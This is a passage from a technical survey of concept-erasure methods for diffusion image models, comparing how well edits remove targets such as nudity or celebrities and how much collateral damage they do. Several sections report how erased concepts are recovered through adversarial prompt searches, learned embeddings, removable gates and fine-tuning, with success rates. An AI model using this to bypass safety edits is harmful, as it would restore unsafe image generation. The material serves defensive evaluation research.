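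Larger benchmarks try to solve this problem by putting every method through the same tests. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods on 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten pieces of intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, and three kinds of unsafe content. They wrote 16,000 prompts for each concept. By their count, the papers that introduced these methods had used between one and 50, apart from tests on unsafe content. They list ESD with one prompt per concept, which seems too low. That figure fits ESD's test on object classes, but its user study used 40 prompts for each artist.

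Two of their tests look for damage that FID and the overall CLIP score can miss:

- To find out whether an edit also removes similar concepts, Moon and colleagues take the 100 dictionary words that CLIP rates as closest to the target. They generate ten images for each word and count how many still show the right thing.
- To find out whether an edited model ignores the rest of a prompt that names the target, they list the other objects in the prompt. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then checks whether each object appears in the image.

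No method came out best on every measure. The seven methods include SLD, which changes no weights, as well as UCE, ESD, Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia, so the choice of weights varies along with almost everything else. The vision-language model used for the automatic checks correctly identified 83.2% of images of Disney characters and 82.5% of images in artists' styles, so small differences between methods may not be real. The benchmark also leaves out ordinary objects, on the grounds that few people would want to remove something as general as a car, but this is the category in which ESD-u and UCE did the most clearly measured damage.

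Two years later, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) still described results in this field as hard to compare, which they attribute in *eval-unlearn* to differences in datasets, metrics and settings between papers. Their software library tests twelve methods, nearly always on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same nine measures. These cover removal, resistance to attack, image quality and how well other concepts are preserved. A public leaderboard compares the twelve methods on removing nudity, and the researchers report substantial trade-offs there between removal and image quality.

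By default, though, the library runs each method with standard settings or the ones from its original paper, so the methods are tested with the same prompts and measures but their edits differ in strength. Mansi and colleagues let users change each method's settings and add new methods. Someone could therefore train ESD-x, ESD-u and a whole-U-Net version at several strengths each, then compare the models that remove equal amounts of nudity.

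## Damage to concepts that resemble the removed one

Researchers can measure which other concepts an edited model loses even without a comparison at equal strength. In the worked example with Van Gogh and Monet, editing the key and value matrices also shifted a neighbour whose text vector overlapped with the target's. Experiments on real models confirm that edits damage neighbouring concepts, but they also show damage to concepts that have little in common with the target.

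### Which concepts a removal affects

Bui and colleagues removed one concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then checked how well the model could still draw others. For each of these concepts, they generated 200 images from the original model and 200 from the edited one, using the same starting noise. They scored how well each image fitted the concept's name with CLIP and averaged the difference:

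$$\delta(p) = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200}\big[S_{\text{original},\,i}(p) - S_{\text{edited},\,i}(p)\big]$$

A larger $\delta(p)$ means the edit harmed concept $p$ more. Removing "nudity" harmed "naked", "men", "women" and "person", but hardly affected "bamboo" or "garbage truck". Removing "garbage truck" harmed "boat", "car" and "bus", but hardly affected "women".

These two removals may have changed different weights. In their main experiments, Bui and colleagues trained weights outside cross-attention to remove nudity and only cross-attention weights to remove anything else. They don't say whether they did the same in the sensitivity study. If they did, only the garbage truck result is evidence about cross-attention edits.

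They also found that similarity between text embeddings didn't predict the harm. Apart from "naked", the empty prompt was the closest to "nudity", yet its score fell the least. "A photo" and "president" were both close to "nudity", but the edit affected them differently.

This is weak evidence against the overlap argument. The test covered only a handful of concepts and one target, nudity. For nudity, the edit probably changed weights that don't take the text embedding as input. The empty prompt is also a special case, because it describes nothing, so a picture can hardly fit it worse than before, and because methods like this one often use it as the anchor.

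The damage wasn't limited to lookalikes in the five-class experiment by Bui and colleagues, where UCE did the most harm to the objects it was meant to keep. The earlier figures counted only the classifier's first guess. A looser test asks whether the right class is among its top five guesses:

| Method | Removed objects missing from the top five | Kept objects in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 97.6% |
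| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% |
| Concept Ablation | 96.8% | 66.5% |
| Bui and colleagues | 96.1% | 79.9% |

UCE still removes the most but preserves the least. In half of its pictures of kept objects, the right class wasn't even among the top five predictions. The ten classes include churches, golf balls and tench (a fish), which don't look much alike.

### The Side Effect Evaluation benchmark

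*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) introduces a much larger test, the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE). It has 79 everyday objects from COCO in 11 categories, such as vehicles, animals and furniture. A prompt can give an object one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, or leave any of these out. That makes $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ prompts per object, from "cup" to "small red wooden cup", and 5,056 in total. Each model generates four images per prompt.

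If someone removes "cup", the edited model should fail on all 64 cup prompts and succeed on everything else. Saha and colleagues tested six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

- UCE and RECE, which repeats a closed-form edit to catch what remains of the concept
- MACE, the hybrid of adapters and a closed-form step
- SPM, which trains very small adapters
- ESD, without specifying the variant
- AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder

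The evaluation used CLIP and three visual question-answering models, and their averages for each method agreed to within about three points. The table gives the CLIP figures. The last column comes from a separate test of attribute leakage, in which a property such as "wooden" moves from the removed object to another object.

| Method | Target and its variants still drawn | Other concepts still drawn | Attribute found on the other object |
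|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

The "other concepts" column covers all 78 remaining objects, most of them unrelated to the target, yet the share drawn correctly fell by at least 25 percentage points. The drop was larger for objects that closely resemble the target. After "cup" was removed, success on "wine glass" fell from 91.2% to 47.4% with UCE and to 41.5% with SPM.

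UCE preserved other concepts best in SEE but worst in the five-class experiment. SEE removes a single target rather than five, and the two groups may have given UCE different concepts to preserve. A method's ranking in one test is therefore a poor guide to its ranking in another.

RECE removed about 7 points more of the target than UCE and lost about 9 points more of everything else. This seems to fit the usual tradeoff, in which stronger edits do more damage. Strength can't be the whole explanation, though, because SPM and ESD removed less of the target than UCE and also lost more of everything else.

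Saha and colleagues also found that removal damaged kept concepts more when their text embeddings were closer to the target's, the opposite of what Bui and colleagues found for nudity. SEE is the better test of this for cross-attention edits, since it covers far more concepts and most of its methods work on the text side of the model.

In one of their examples, none of the methods shown could draw a blue chair after "blue couch" was removed, which shows how closeness in the text can cause damage. "Blue" has the same vector in both phrases, as "Bill" does in Bill Clinton and Bill Murray, so an edit that changes its key or value in one also changes it in the other.

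### Related prompts that bring the target back

Methods that damage similar concepts also often fail to remove everything they should. In SEE, every method shown in one example removed "bird" but still drew a red bird. The further a prompt was from the target's plain name, the more often the model still drew the target.

The failures were more serious when Saha and colleagues removed a whole category by name and then prompted the model for its members. Before they removed "vehicle", CLIP recognised a vehicle in 95.7% of images for prompts such as "car" and "red car". Afterwards, it still recognised one in 91.6% to 95.4% of images, depending on the removal method. In seven of the 11 categories, every method left this share above 80%, although Saha and colleagues count eight in the paper's text.

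How much of a category disappears doesn't seem to depend on how well the name describes its members. COCO's "outdoor" category includes traffic lights and benches, and few people would expect removing the word to remove benches. But the largest falls in recognition were also in oddly named categories. Removing "kitchen" reduced recognition of its objects from 94.5% to between 58.9% and 66.1%, so it affected forks and cups far more than removing "vehicle" affected cars.

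When Saha and colleagues removed all 63 variants of "couch" in one edit, the models still drew couches. Removing the variants one by one was more effective, but the researchers measured only how well the target disappeared in this comparison. A long sequence of edits could easily do more damage than a single edit to the models' ability to draw other furniture.

### Attributes that move to another object

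To test for leakage, Saha and colleagues used prompts that give the removed object an attribute and add a second object. After they removed "bench", for example, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. The attention maps show that the influence of the word "wooden" had moved to the bird.

Diffusion models make this mistake even without an edit. In the original model, the attribute appeared on the second object 35.0% of the time, and removing a concept raised this rate by 17 to 26 percentage points. The change is clearest for colour, where leakage rose from 20.4% to between 45.5% and 50.1% for the four methods with separate figures. Size is harder to interpret because the original model's leakage was already 55.3%, and whether a donut counts as large is partly a matter of opinion.

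Part of this leakage may happen whenever an object disappears, regardless of how the edit removed it. If the prompt still contains "wooden" but there is no bench to apply it to, the model may make something else in the picture wooden. Researchers could separate this effect from damage done by the edit by giving the original model the same prompt without the word "bench", a control that SEE doesn't include.

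### Damage within a category and beyond it

SEE doesn't show whether cross-attention edits spread damage differently from other edits. Lee and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested both ESD variants on several kinds of kept concepts. They removed the styles of 100 artists together, then measured the effect on 100 other artists, 100 celebrities and ordinary COCO captions.

| Method | CLIP score, removed styles | CLIP score, other styles | Celebrities recognised | FID, COCO captions |
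|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.63 | 28.96 | 90.9% | 14.04 |
| ESD-x | 20.89 | 21.21 | 81.4% | 15.19 |
| ESD-u | 19.66 | 19.55 | 29.3% | 17.07 |
| UCE | 21.31 | 25.70 | 3.7% | 77.72 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 10.8% | 12.71 |
| Concept Pinpoint Eraser | 20.67 | 28.95 | 89.8% | 14.20 |

ESD-x, which trains cross-attention, reduced the score for removed styles by 8.7 points, and ESD-u, which trains the other layers, reduced it by 10.0, so the two edits were fairly similar in strength. But ESD-x reduced recognition of celebrities by 9 points, while ESD-u reduced it by 62. This supports cross-attention editing much more strongly than the handful of Van Gogh pictures does, although ESD-u's slightly stronger removal could explain some of the difference in celebrity recognition.

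ESD-x removed artists' styles in general but had little effect on most celebrities. The score for other artists fell by 7.8 points, almost as much as for the targeted artists.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem when they removed 50 celebrities. A face detector recognised 90.9% of other celebrities before the removal, but only 28.2% after ESD-u and 10.4% after ESD-x, which edits cross-attention. Editing cross-attention can therefore make nearly everyone in the target's category unrecognisable. This doesn't prove that ESD-x is less precise than ESD-u, because it also removed more of its targets, leaving 7.3% recognisable compared with 21.2% for ESD-u.

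UCE and MACE also edit cross-attention, but they lost nearly all the celebrities when removing styles, though MACE kept other artists almost intact. In the celebrity experiment, MACE used other celebrities and COCO captions as concepts to preserve. It preserved those well but damaged styles and cartoon characters. Protecting a list of concepts can reduce the damage to one category and still leave another unprotected, even when the method changes only cross-attention.

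The nudity experiment partly fills a gap in the earlier comparisons, which did not measure damage from ESD-x. Lee and colleagues' detector counted 743 exposed body parts in images from the original model, 315 after ESD-x and 123 after ESD-u. The CLIP score on COCO captions fell by 0.65 points with ESD-x and 1.13 with ESD-u, or about 0.15 and 0.18 points per 100 detections removed. On this measure, ESD-x did less damage mostly because it removed less nudity. However, the CLIP score is poor at detecting specific damage, so the two edits could still differ in ways it misses.

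### Protecting the concept that changes most

Researchers have proposed several methods to reduce the damage. The results for each come from the team that designed it, and none of them is among the six in SEE.

Bui and colleagues protect whichever concept the edit is currently disturbing most. Their training objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{p}\; \|\epsilon_\theta(c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(a)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta(p) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(p)\|_2^2$$

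The first term trains the prediction for the target $c$ to match the original model's prediction for a neutral prompt $a$. The second term keeps the prediction for concept $p$ unchanged. At each training step, the method searches for the $p$ whose prediction has changed most, then updates the weights to reduce both terms.

The search is limited to a list of candidates because searching arbitrary text vectors soon led to vectors that produced only a plain background. Bui and colleagues start from 3,000 common English words and keep the 100 closest to the target in text embedding, or 50 for nudity. This is a little awkward, since they argue that closeness in text is a poor guide to how much a removal harms other concepts. For "garbage truck", the candidates include "bus" and "vehicle", but also "divorce" and "yeah". During one training run, the protected word changed from "truck" to "title",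 then "morning", then "great".

How well protection works depends on which concept is protected. When "garbage truck" was removed, always protecting "road" worked better than protecting the empty prompt, and protecting the most affected word worked best. For nudity, protecting "person" worked much better than protecting a neutral prompt.

In the five-class experiment, the method kept 79.9% of other objects within the classifier's top five guesses, compared with 66.5% for Concept Ablation, the best of the older methods. The original model scored 97.6%, so the method still did considerable damage. In exchange, it removed target objects slightly less thoroughly than UCE, with 96.1% missing from the top five compared with UCE's 100%.

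Bui and colleagues tried replacing the English word list with CLIP's own list of tokens, leaving out the meaningless ones. Measured by the classifier's first guess, this raised preservation from 63.8% to 69.2% and lowered removal from 98.7% to 97.9%. Reducing the number of candidates from 100 to 20 lowered preservation only slightly, from 63.8% to 63.3%.

Bui and colleagues' method had a smaller advantage when removing artists' styles. It removed the targeted styles more thoroughly than UCE, with a CLIP score of 21.57 on those styles compared with 24.47 for UCE, but UCE disturbed other artists' styles less.

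### A gate that depends on the prompt

Concept Pinpoint Eraser, the gated method that Lee and colleagues propose, adds this term to the keys and values of each cross-attention layer:

$$R(E) = U_4^\top U_3\,E\,f(E), \qquad f(E) = A\,S(v^\top E A)$$

where $E$ holds the prompt's token vectors, $U_3$ and $U_4$ are small trained matrices, and $v$ is a trained vector. The matrix $A$ is a small attention map that mixes information between tokens:

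$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(U_1E)^\top(U_2E)}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

$S$ then gives every token a gate value between 0 and 1. If the gate is near 0, the token's key and value stay almost unchanged.

This can help with names that begin with the same word, because the gate can also use the surname and change "Bill" only when "Clinton" follows.

Training moves the target's keys and values towards those of a replacement and slightly beyond. An additional loss makes $R(E)$ small for a few concepts that a language model suggests as close to the target. To extend the protection beyond those few, Lee and colleagues add noise to them and train on random mixtures of pairs. They also train the gate against text embeddings meant to bring the target back.

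After 50 celebrities were removed, the face detector recognised the targets in 0.37% of images and other celebrities in 88.3%, close to the 90.9% measured before removal.

| Version | Removed celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised | CLIP score, artists' styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.35% | 90.86% | 28.96 |
| Full method | 0.37% | 88.26% | 29.01 |
| Without the gate | 9.83% | 83.96% | 25.64 |
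| Without the loss that protects similar concepts | 0.07% | 72.54% | 28.12 |

Without the gate, the edit still preserved most other celebrities, but it removed the targets less thoroughly and damaged artists' styles. The protective loss mattered more for other celebrities, raising recognition of them by almost 16 points while reducing removal of the targets by only 0.3 points. This would be expected if the loss trains mostly on similar people.

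Concept Pinpoint Eraser removed styles slightly less thoroughly than ESD-u, with a CLIP score of 20.67 against 19.66 (lower means stronger removal), but it left other styles and celebrities almost unchanged.

The gate adds less than 0.01% to the model's size for each concept. But because the gate is nonlinear, a developer can't merge it into the existing key and value matrices, so anyone with the model's files could delete it and restore the original model.

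### Removing only what other concepts don't share

CARE, the method of Upman and colleagues, shrinks the parts of the target's value vector $t$ that kept concepts share, which gives an adjusted direction $d$. During generation, each value $v$ in the prompt then changes as follows:

$$v \;\leftarrow\; v - g\big(\cos(t, v)\big)\,\frac{\langle d, v\rangle}{\langle d, d\rangle}\,d$$

The gate $g$ is close to zero unless $v$ resembles the target. The rest of the formula subtracts the component of $v$ along $d$. AdaVD, the earlier method that CARE builds on, uses $t$ in place of $d$.

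In removing Bruce Lee, CARE lowered the target's CLIP score from 30.77 to 18.42, while AdaVD lowered it to 20.67. CARE also changed pictures of Tom Cruise less, with an FID of 5.89 compared with 13.11 for AdaVD. These FID values seem to measure distance from the original model's own pictures, so they aren't comparable with the COCO figures.

CARE doesn't outperform AdaVD in every case. When CARE removed Melania Trump, pictures of Anne Hathaway changed slightly more than with AdaVD. When it removed Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob together, it removed Mickey less completely than AdaVD did. CARE lowered Mickey's CLIP score from 26.57 to 22.56, while AdaVD lowered it to 19.73.

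The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly CARE avoids the directions of kept concepts, with smaller values giving more protection. Upman and colleagues describe it as a continuous trade-off, but their test on Bruce Lee shows a sudden change:

| $\gamma$ | CLIP score, Bruce Lee (removed) | FID, Tom Cruise (kept) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29.99 | 4.09 |
| 0.10 | 30.01 | 4.42 |
| 0.20 | 17.19 | 6.53 |
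| 0.50 | 17.27 | 7.56 |
| 1.00 | 17.65 | 10.06 |
| AdaVD (no protection) | 18.95 | 11.72 |

At 0.10, the model still draws Bruce Lee almost as well as before, but at 0.20 it no longer draws him. The test used one random seed, so the exact value at which this change happens may not be reliable. Someone using CARE on a new concept would still need to check that the concept had disappeared, because a low FID alone could mean that the method had done nothing.

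The kept concepts also shouldn't be too similar to the target. When the list contained people similar to Bruce Lee, his score rose from 17.19 to 22.88 because the method protected much of what made him recognisable. Protecting a neighbour weakened the removal in the worked example too. But this list also made pictures of Tom Cruise worse, with an FID of 9.98, and the worked example doesn't explain that.

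Upman and colleagues copied the results for other methods from the AdaVD paper's evaluation instead of running them again. Some of these methods are weak baselines. In the copied results, Bruce Lee's CLIP score after Concept Ablation is 31.35, higher than before the edit, so that version apparently removed nothing. Comparing Upman's method with AdaVD is more informative because the two differ mainly in the direction they subtract.

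### Stopping the edit earlier, or changing a single block

A closed-form edit usually tries to make the target's keys and values identical to the anchor's, even if they started far apart. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, argue that this moves the weights further than necessary. Their method trains only the key and value matrices, and stops penalizing the target once it has moved far enough. For a target vector $c$ and an anchor vector $a$, the two main losses are

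$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}} = \max\big(\text{sim}(Wc,\,W^{o}c) - m_{\text{push}},\; 0\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pull}} = \max\left(m_{\text{pull}} - \frac{\text{sim}(Wc,\,W^{o}a)}{\text{sim}(W^{o}c,\,W^{o}a)},\; 0\right)$$

where sim is cosine similarity. The push loss is zero once the target's similarity to its old output has fallen to $m_{\text{push}}$. The pull loss makes sure that the target keeps a given share of its original similarity to the anchor. Without it, an edit that removes Barack Obama could also remove what his name shares with "person", and damage Will Smith.

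Chatthee and colleagues set $m_{\text{pull}}$ to 0.40, so a target that starts with a similarity of 0.9 to its anchor must keep at least 0.36, and one that starts at 0.4 must keep at least 0.16. Because the minimum scales with the starting similarity, the same setting can apply in every layer, even though the layers start with different similarities. Two smaller losses preserve the direction of the anchor's output and the model's predictions for an empty prompt. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the push and pull losses don't stop the target's keys from becoming much longer or shorter, which would also change the attention.

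The experiments come closer to a fair comparison than most. Chatthee and colleagues vary the strength of their own method, and of the older methods that have a strength setting, then plot removal against damage. They also measure damage on 50 other celebrities and 50 other styles that the method never saw in training. They report that their method has the best trade-off on celebrities and styles, and that on nudity it roughly matches DUO, a method that trains on preferences between images. They also report the best trade-off on characters and products such as Mickey Mouse and the MacBook, but they measured damage there only on COCO captions, which may miss harm to other cartoon characters.

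Raising $m_{\text{push}}$ lets the target stay closer to its old output, which protects other concepts but removes less of the target. The older methods' curves show the same trade-off, so their results are easier to compare with this method's than with those of a method tested at a single strength.

Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, limit the edit to one part of the U-Net. They choose it with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The hope is that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, whereas a single neuron often responds to several. The method has four steps:

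1. Find the transformer block whose features are most strongly linked to the target. For nakedness, strong features appeared in a block in the downsampling half of the U-Net.
2. Run the model on a small set of prompts and record the block's inputs and outputs.
3. Reduce the target's features in what the block adds to the image, and convert the result back into ordinary activations.
4. Train the block to produce these corrected outputs from the recorded inputs.

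The finished model doesn't include the autoencoder, so nobody can undo the edit by deleting the autoencoder. Xiahou and colleagues call the chosen part a cross-attention block, but a transformer block in these models also contains self-attention and feed-forward layers, so the method may not strictly be a cross-attention edit.

The experiments mainly used SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL that can generate an image in one step. Across four concepts, the reported removal rate was 36 percentage points higher than that of the best older method. This gap may partly reflect the choice of model, because many older methods were designed for models that take tens of steps. Training the block on recorded activations also took 46% less computation than running the full diffusion process during training.

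Xiahou and colleagues report better removal with no loss of image quality or fit to the prompt. Those are broad measures, though, and neither would necessarily fall if removing one artist's style also damaged a few similar styles.

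## Whether the concept stays removed

An edit fails if a different prompt can still produce the target concept, even if every other concept is left intact. Edits to the key and value matrices are especially vulnerable, because the rest of the U-Net may still be able to generate the target from some other input.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, give the example of removing "car". If the edit only changes how cross-attention handles that word, it doesn't account for jeeps also being cars, so the model may still draw them. Saha and colleagues similarly found that removing "vehicle" barely affected cars. The removed concept can also return if someone searches for an input that produces it, or if a developer later trains the model on new images.

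When Gandikota and colleagues introduced ESD, they described the removal as permanent and claimed that users couldn't get around it even with access to the model's weights. Later tests, including some by two of the same researchers, contradict this.

### Avoiding a concept or making it unlikely

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two possible effects of an edit. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the sampler towards the concept, but the model can still generate it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to generate the concept whatever the input. The prompt may still steer the sampler towards the concept, but the model generates something close to it instead.

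ESD is derived as a way to remove the concept from the model, but its loss corrects the model only for prompts that name the concept. In Lu's tests, both ESD variants were closer to avoidance than to removal.

The tests used ten objects and three artists' styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides ESD, UCE and RECE, they covered gradient ascent, which makes the model worse at predicting noise in images of the target, and two other methods. STEREO searches for inputs that still produce the target and removes them together. Task Vector first fine-tunes the U-Net to draw the target more readily, giving weights $\theta_{\text{target}}$, and then moves the original weights $\theta^*$ in the opposite direction:

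$$\theta = \theta^* - 1.75\,(\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta^*)$$

The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the target object. The "learned embedding" and "adversarial prompt" tests each search for an input that brings the target back. In the "continued image" test, the original model does the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model does the rest. The last column gives accuracy on concepts the edit should have left alone.

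| Method | Weights changed | Plain prompt | Learned embedding | Adversarial prompt | Continued image | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Key and value matrices | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | Cross-attention | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | Cross-attention | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | Outside cross-attention | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
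| Task Vector | U-Net | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | Not stated | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | Not stated | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 52.8% |

Every method looks successful with plain prompts, but UCE's models drew the target in 71.2% of images when given a learned embedding. That is not far below the original model's 78.0% in the continued-image test.

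The continued-image test shows what the edited model can do with a picture that already contains traces of the target. It poses no practical threat, since anyone who runs it already has a model that draws the concept. UCE leaves the layers that process image features unchanged, and its models finished the target in 62.1% of cases. ESD-u changes those layers, and its rate was 36.9%. When the original model did only five steps, the rates were closer, at 42.7% for UCE and 32.5% for ESD-u.

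Lu and colleagues also had the edited models fill in a masked square in pictures of the target. The classifier still recognised the target in 62% to 69% of the completed pictures, compared with 78% for the original model. These figures are weak evidence, because the mask covered only 19% of the picture and the classifier also saw the rest. CLIP scores for the masked area alone distinguish the methods better. The original model scored 29.5, UCE and ESD-x about 27, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7.

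The methods that best resisted recovery of the removed concept also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. After gradient ascent or STEREO, the model could draw unrelated concepts only about half the time. Some of the apparent robustness could be general damage, since a model that draws badly will also draw the target badly. But damage can't be the whole explanation, because after gradient ascent the model still drew 52.2% of unrelated concepts correctly, while a learned embedding recovered the target in only 0.6% of images.

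Lu and colleagues also examined what the models generated in place of the target as the edits became stronger. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to settle on one substitute, while ESD produced more varied images, similar to those the model generates without a prompt. The researchers take a consistent substitute as a sign of destruction, but acknowledge that avoidance can produce one too. For example, Concept Ablation is designed to give a consistent substitute, even if it only redirects the prompt.

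Not every method fits neatly into one of the two accounts. STEREO appears to destroy the concept when the test searches for text inputs that might bring it back, but its models drew the target 21.2% of the time when the original model had done ten steps, compared with 3.2% when it had done five.

### Other wordings

Ordinary users often reword prompts without trying to get around the removal. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, training ESD-x on paraphrases prevented only about half of the images of the tower. Gandikota and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the tower by name and prompting with paraphrases. They reported similar results but gave no figures.

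Training on more words doesn't always help with the main target. Gandikota and colleagues trained one ESD-u model on "nudity" and another on a list of 20 terms that also covered violence, drug use and similar subjects. The longer list reduced the share of flagged images in the "shocking" category to 0.16, from 0.41 with "nudity" alone. In the sexual category, the two models were almost equal, at 0.17 and 0.16.

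Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, use prompts that place the target in many everyday contexts. An ordinary edit might teach the model to treat "Henry Cavill" as "a man". Their method, Diversified Unlearning, also uses pairs such as "Henry Cavill waving" and "a man waving", with 20 prompts for each celebrity. It can be added to any method that compares noise predictions, without changing the rest of the loss.

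UCE needs a different version. The text vectors for "Henry Cavill waving" also contain information about waving, so redirecting all of them could damage every picture of someone waving. Pham and colleagues therefore mix the target's token vector $c$ with the average vector $\bar{x}$ of context phrases such as "an actor":

$$c_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha c + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{x}, \qquad \alpha = 0.999$$

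They also add the context phrases to the list of concepts to preserve. Since the mixed vector is almost identical to the original, this longer list may account for much of the difference from ordinary UCE.

The table shows results before and after adding the method. For celebrities, one edit removed ten people together, and a vision-language model then scored how much each picture resembled the person, from 0 to 100. AP is the adversarial preservation method of Bui and colleagues, and ACE is another recent removal method.

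| Method | Resemblance, removed celebrities | Resemblance, kept celebrities | Exposed body parts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8 → 5.5 | 31.7 → 46.2 | 377 → 212 |
| UCE | 4.5 → 2.8 | 31.4 → 24.4 | 253 → 196 |
| AP | 13.6 → 6.1 | 15.0 → 51.2 | 355 → 172 |
| ACE | 29.5 → 13.5 | 76.7 → 75.1 | 39 → 49 |

ESD and AP improved on all three measures. UCE removed more of its targets but preserved other celebrities less well, and after the nudity edit its CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.27 to 29.30. ACE already removed nearly all nudity, and the extra contexts made it slightly worse. For a fifth method, AGE, the paper reports the same score, 12.59, for removed and kept celebrities, which may be a copying error.

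When Pham and colleagues varied the training prompts for ESD, moderately detailed ones worked best. Long descriptions with a setting and a second person weakened the removal, probably because the celebrity's name made up only a small part of the prompt.

The method also helped less with prompts that don't name the target. After AP removed the video game character Mario, pictures from prompts that only hinted at him scored 38.1 for resemblance. Diversified Unlearning reduced this to 33.8. A likely reason for the small improvement is that its training prompts vary the context but always include the name.

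Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, vary the description itself. For their method, TICoE, a language model writes phrases such as "gothic church" and "church tower". Each training step uses a random mixture of the phrases' embeddings:

$$e = \sum_i w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Training on mixtures covers the space between the phrases. A closed-form edit would get this for free because the key and value matrices are linear. If the edited matrix $W$ gives every phrase the anchor's old output $W^{o}a$, it does the same for any mixture:

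$$We = \sum_i w_i W e_i = \sum_i w_i W^{o}a = W^{o}a$$

TICoE needs the mixtures because it works with noise predictions, which don't depend on the text in such a simple way.

TICoE also uses pictures of the target, generated by the original model. A small transformer processes each noisy latent at three sizes, and its output is added to the U-Net's input. The transformer and the U-Net then train together towards ESD's usual target prediction. The pictures can help when the concept is hard to describe, but the model may also learn to avoid a shape or pose that other objects share. One test of this removed "gun" and then prompted for cameras. The original model drew a camera successfully 92.5% of the time. The rate fell to 39.7% with Co-Erasing, an earlier method that uses images, and was 92.1% with TICoE.

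### Deliberate searches

Researchers have recovered removed concepts from many edited models, including models that passed tests with ordinary prompts. How often they succeed depends on the edit, but also on which search they use. The TICoE paper reports two automated searches, UDA and P4D, on models edited to remove guns:

| Method | Guns recovered, UDA | Guns recovered, P4D | FID, COCO captions | Cameras still drawn |
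|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 36% | 8% | 35.56 | 87.3% |
| ESD | 20% | 47% | 31.76 | 68.3% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 64% | 26% | 34.46 | 85.7% |
| SPM | 60% | 24% | 33.43 | 86.4% |
| Co-Erasing | 10% | 15% | 35.94 | 39.7% |
| TICoE | 2% | 4% | 30.86 | 92.1% |

ESD appears more robust than UCE under UDA but much less robust under P4D, so a ranking from one search is weak evidence of which edit is safer overall. The table also doesn't specify the ESD variant, which makes it less useful than Lu's results for comparing edits by scope.

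TICoE does best on every measure shown, but part of its lead may come from choosing a favourable number of phrases. UDA recovered guns in 12%, 20% and 22% of cases with 20, 40 and 50 phrases, compared with 2% at the default setting. There is no obvious reason why the default should do so much better. The wider range of phrases still seems to help, since the rate was 38% without the mixtures. Leaving out the image processing raised the rate less, from 2% to 16%.

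Diversified Unlearning also made searches less successful, though most still worked fairly often. In three versions of a nudity test, it lowered the recovery rate for AP from 46–54% to 39–41%. It helped much more in a test that changes how the model samples images, where resemblance to removed celebrities fell from 39.6 to 14.9. Pham and colleagues suggest that varied prompts bring an edit closer to destroying a concept than to avoiding it. The sampling result fits that idea better than the nudity results do.

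### Further training

People often fine-tune public image models to get a particular drawing style, which can accidentally weaken an earlier edit. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), He, Liu and colleagues used UCE to remove unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the edited model on 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the manga series Naruto. They tried full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and two methods that train small additions, LoRA and its variant DoRA. Human raters judged images from 50 I2P prompts. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter replaced some images with black ones, which the raters could not judge.

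| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| UCE | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Full fine-tuning only | 29 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| UCE, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| LoRA only | 26 | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| UCE, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| DoRA only | 34 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| UCE, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The number of unsafe images rose from 2 after the edit to 8, 11 and 5 after three kinds of fine-tuning. He et al. conclude that edits generally don't survive further training.

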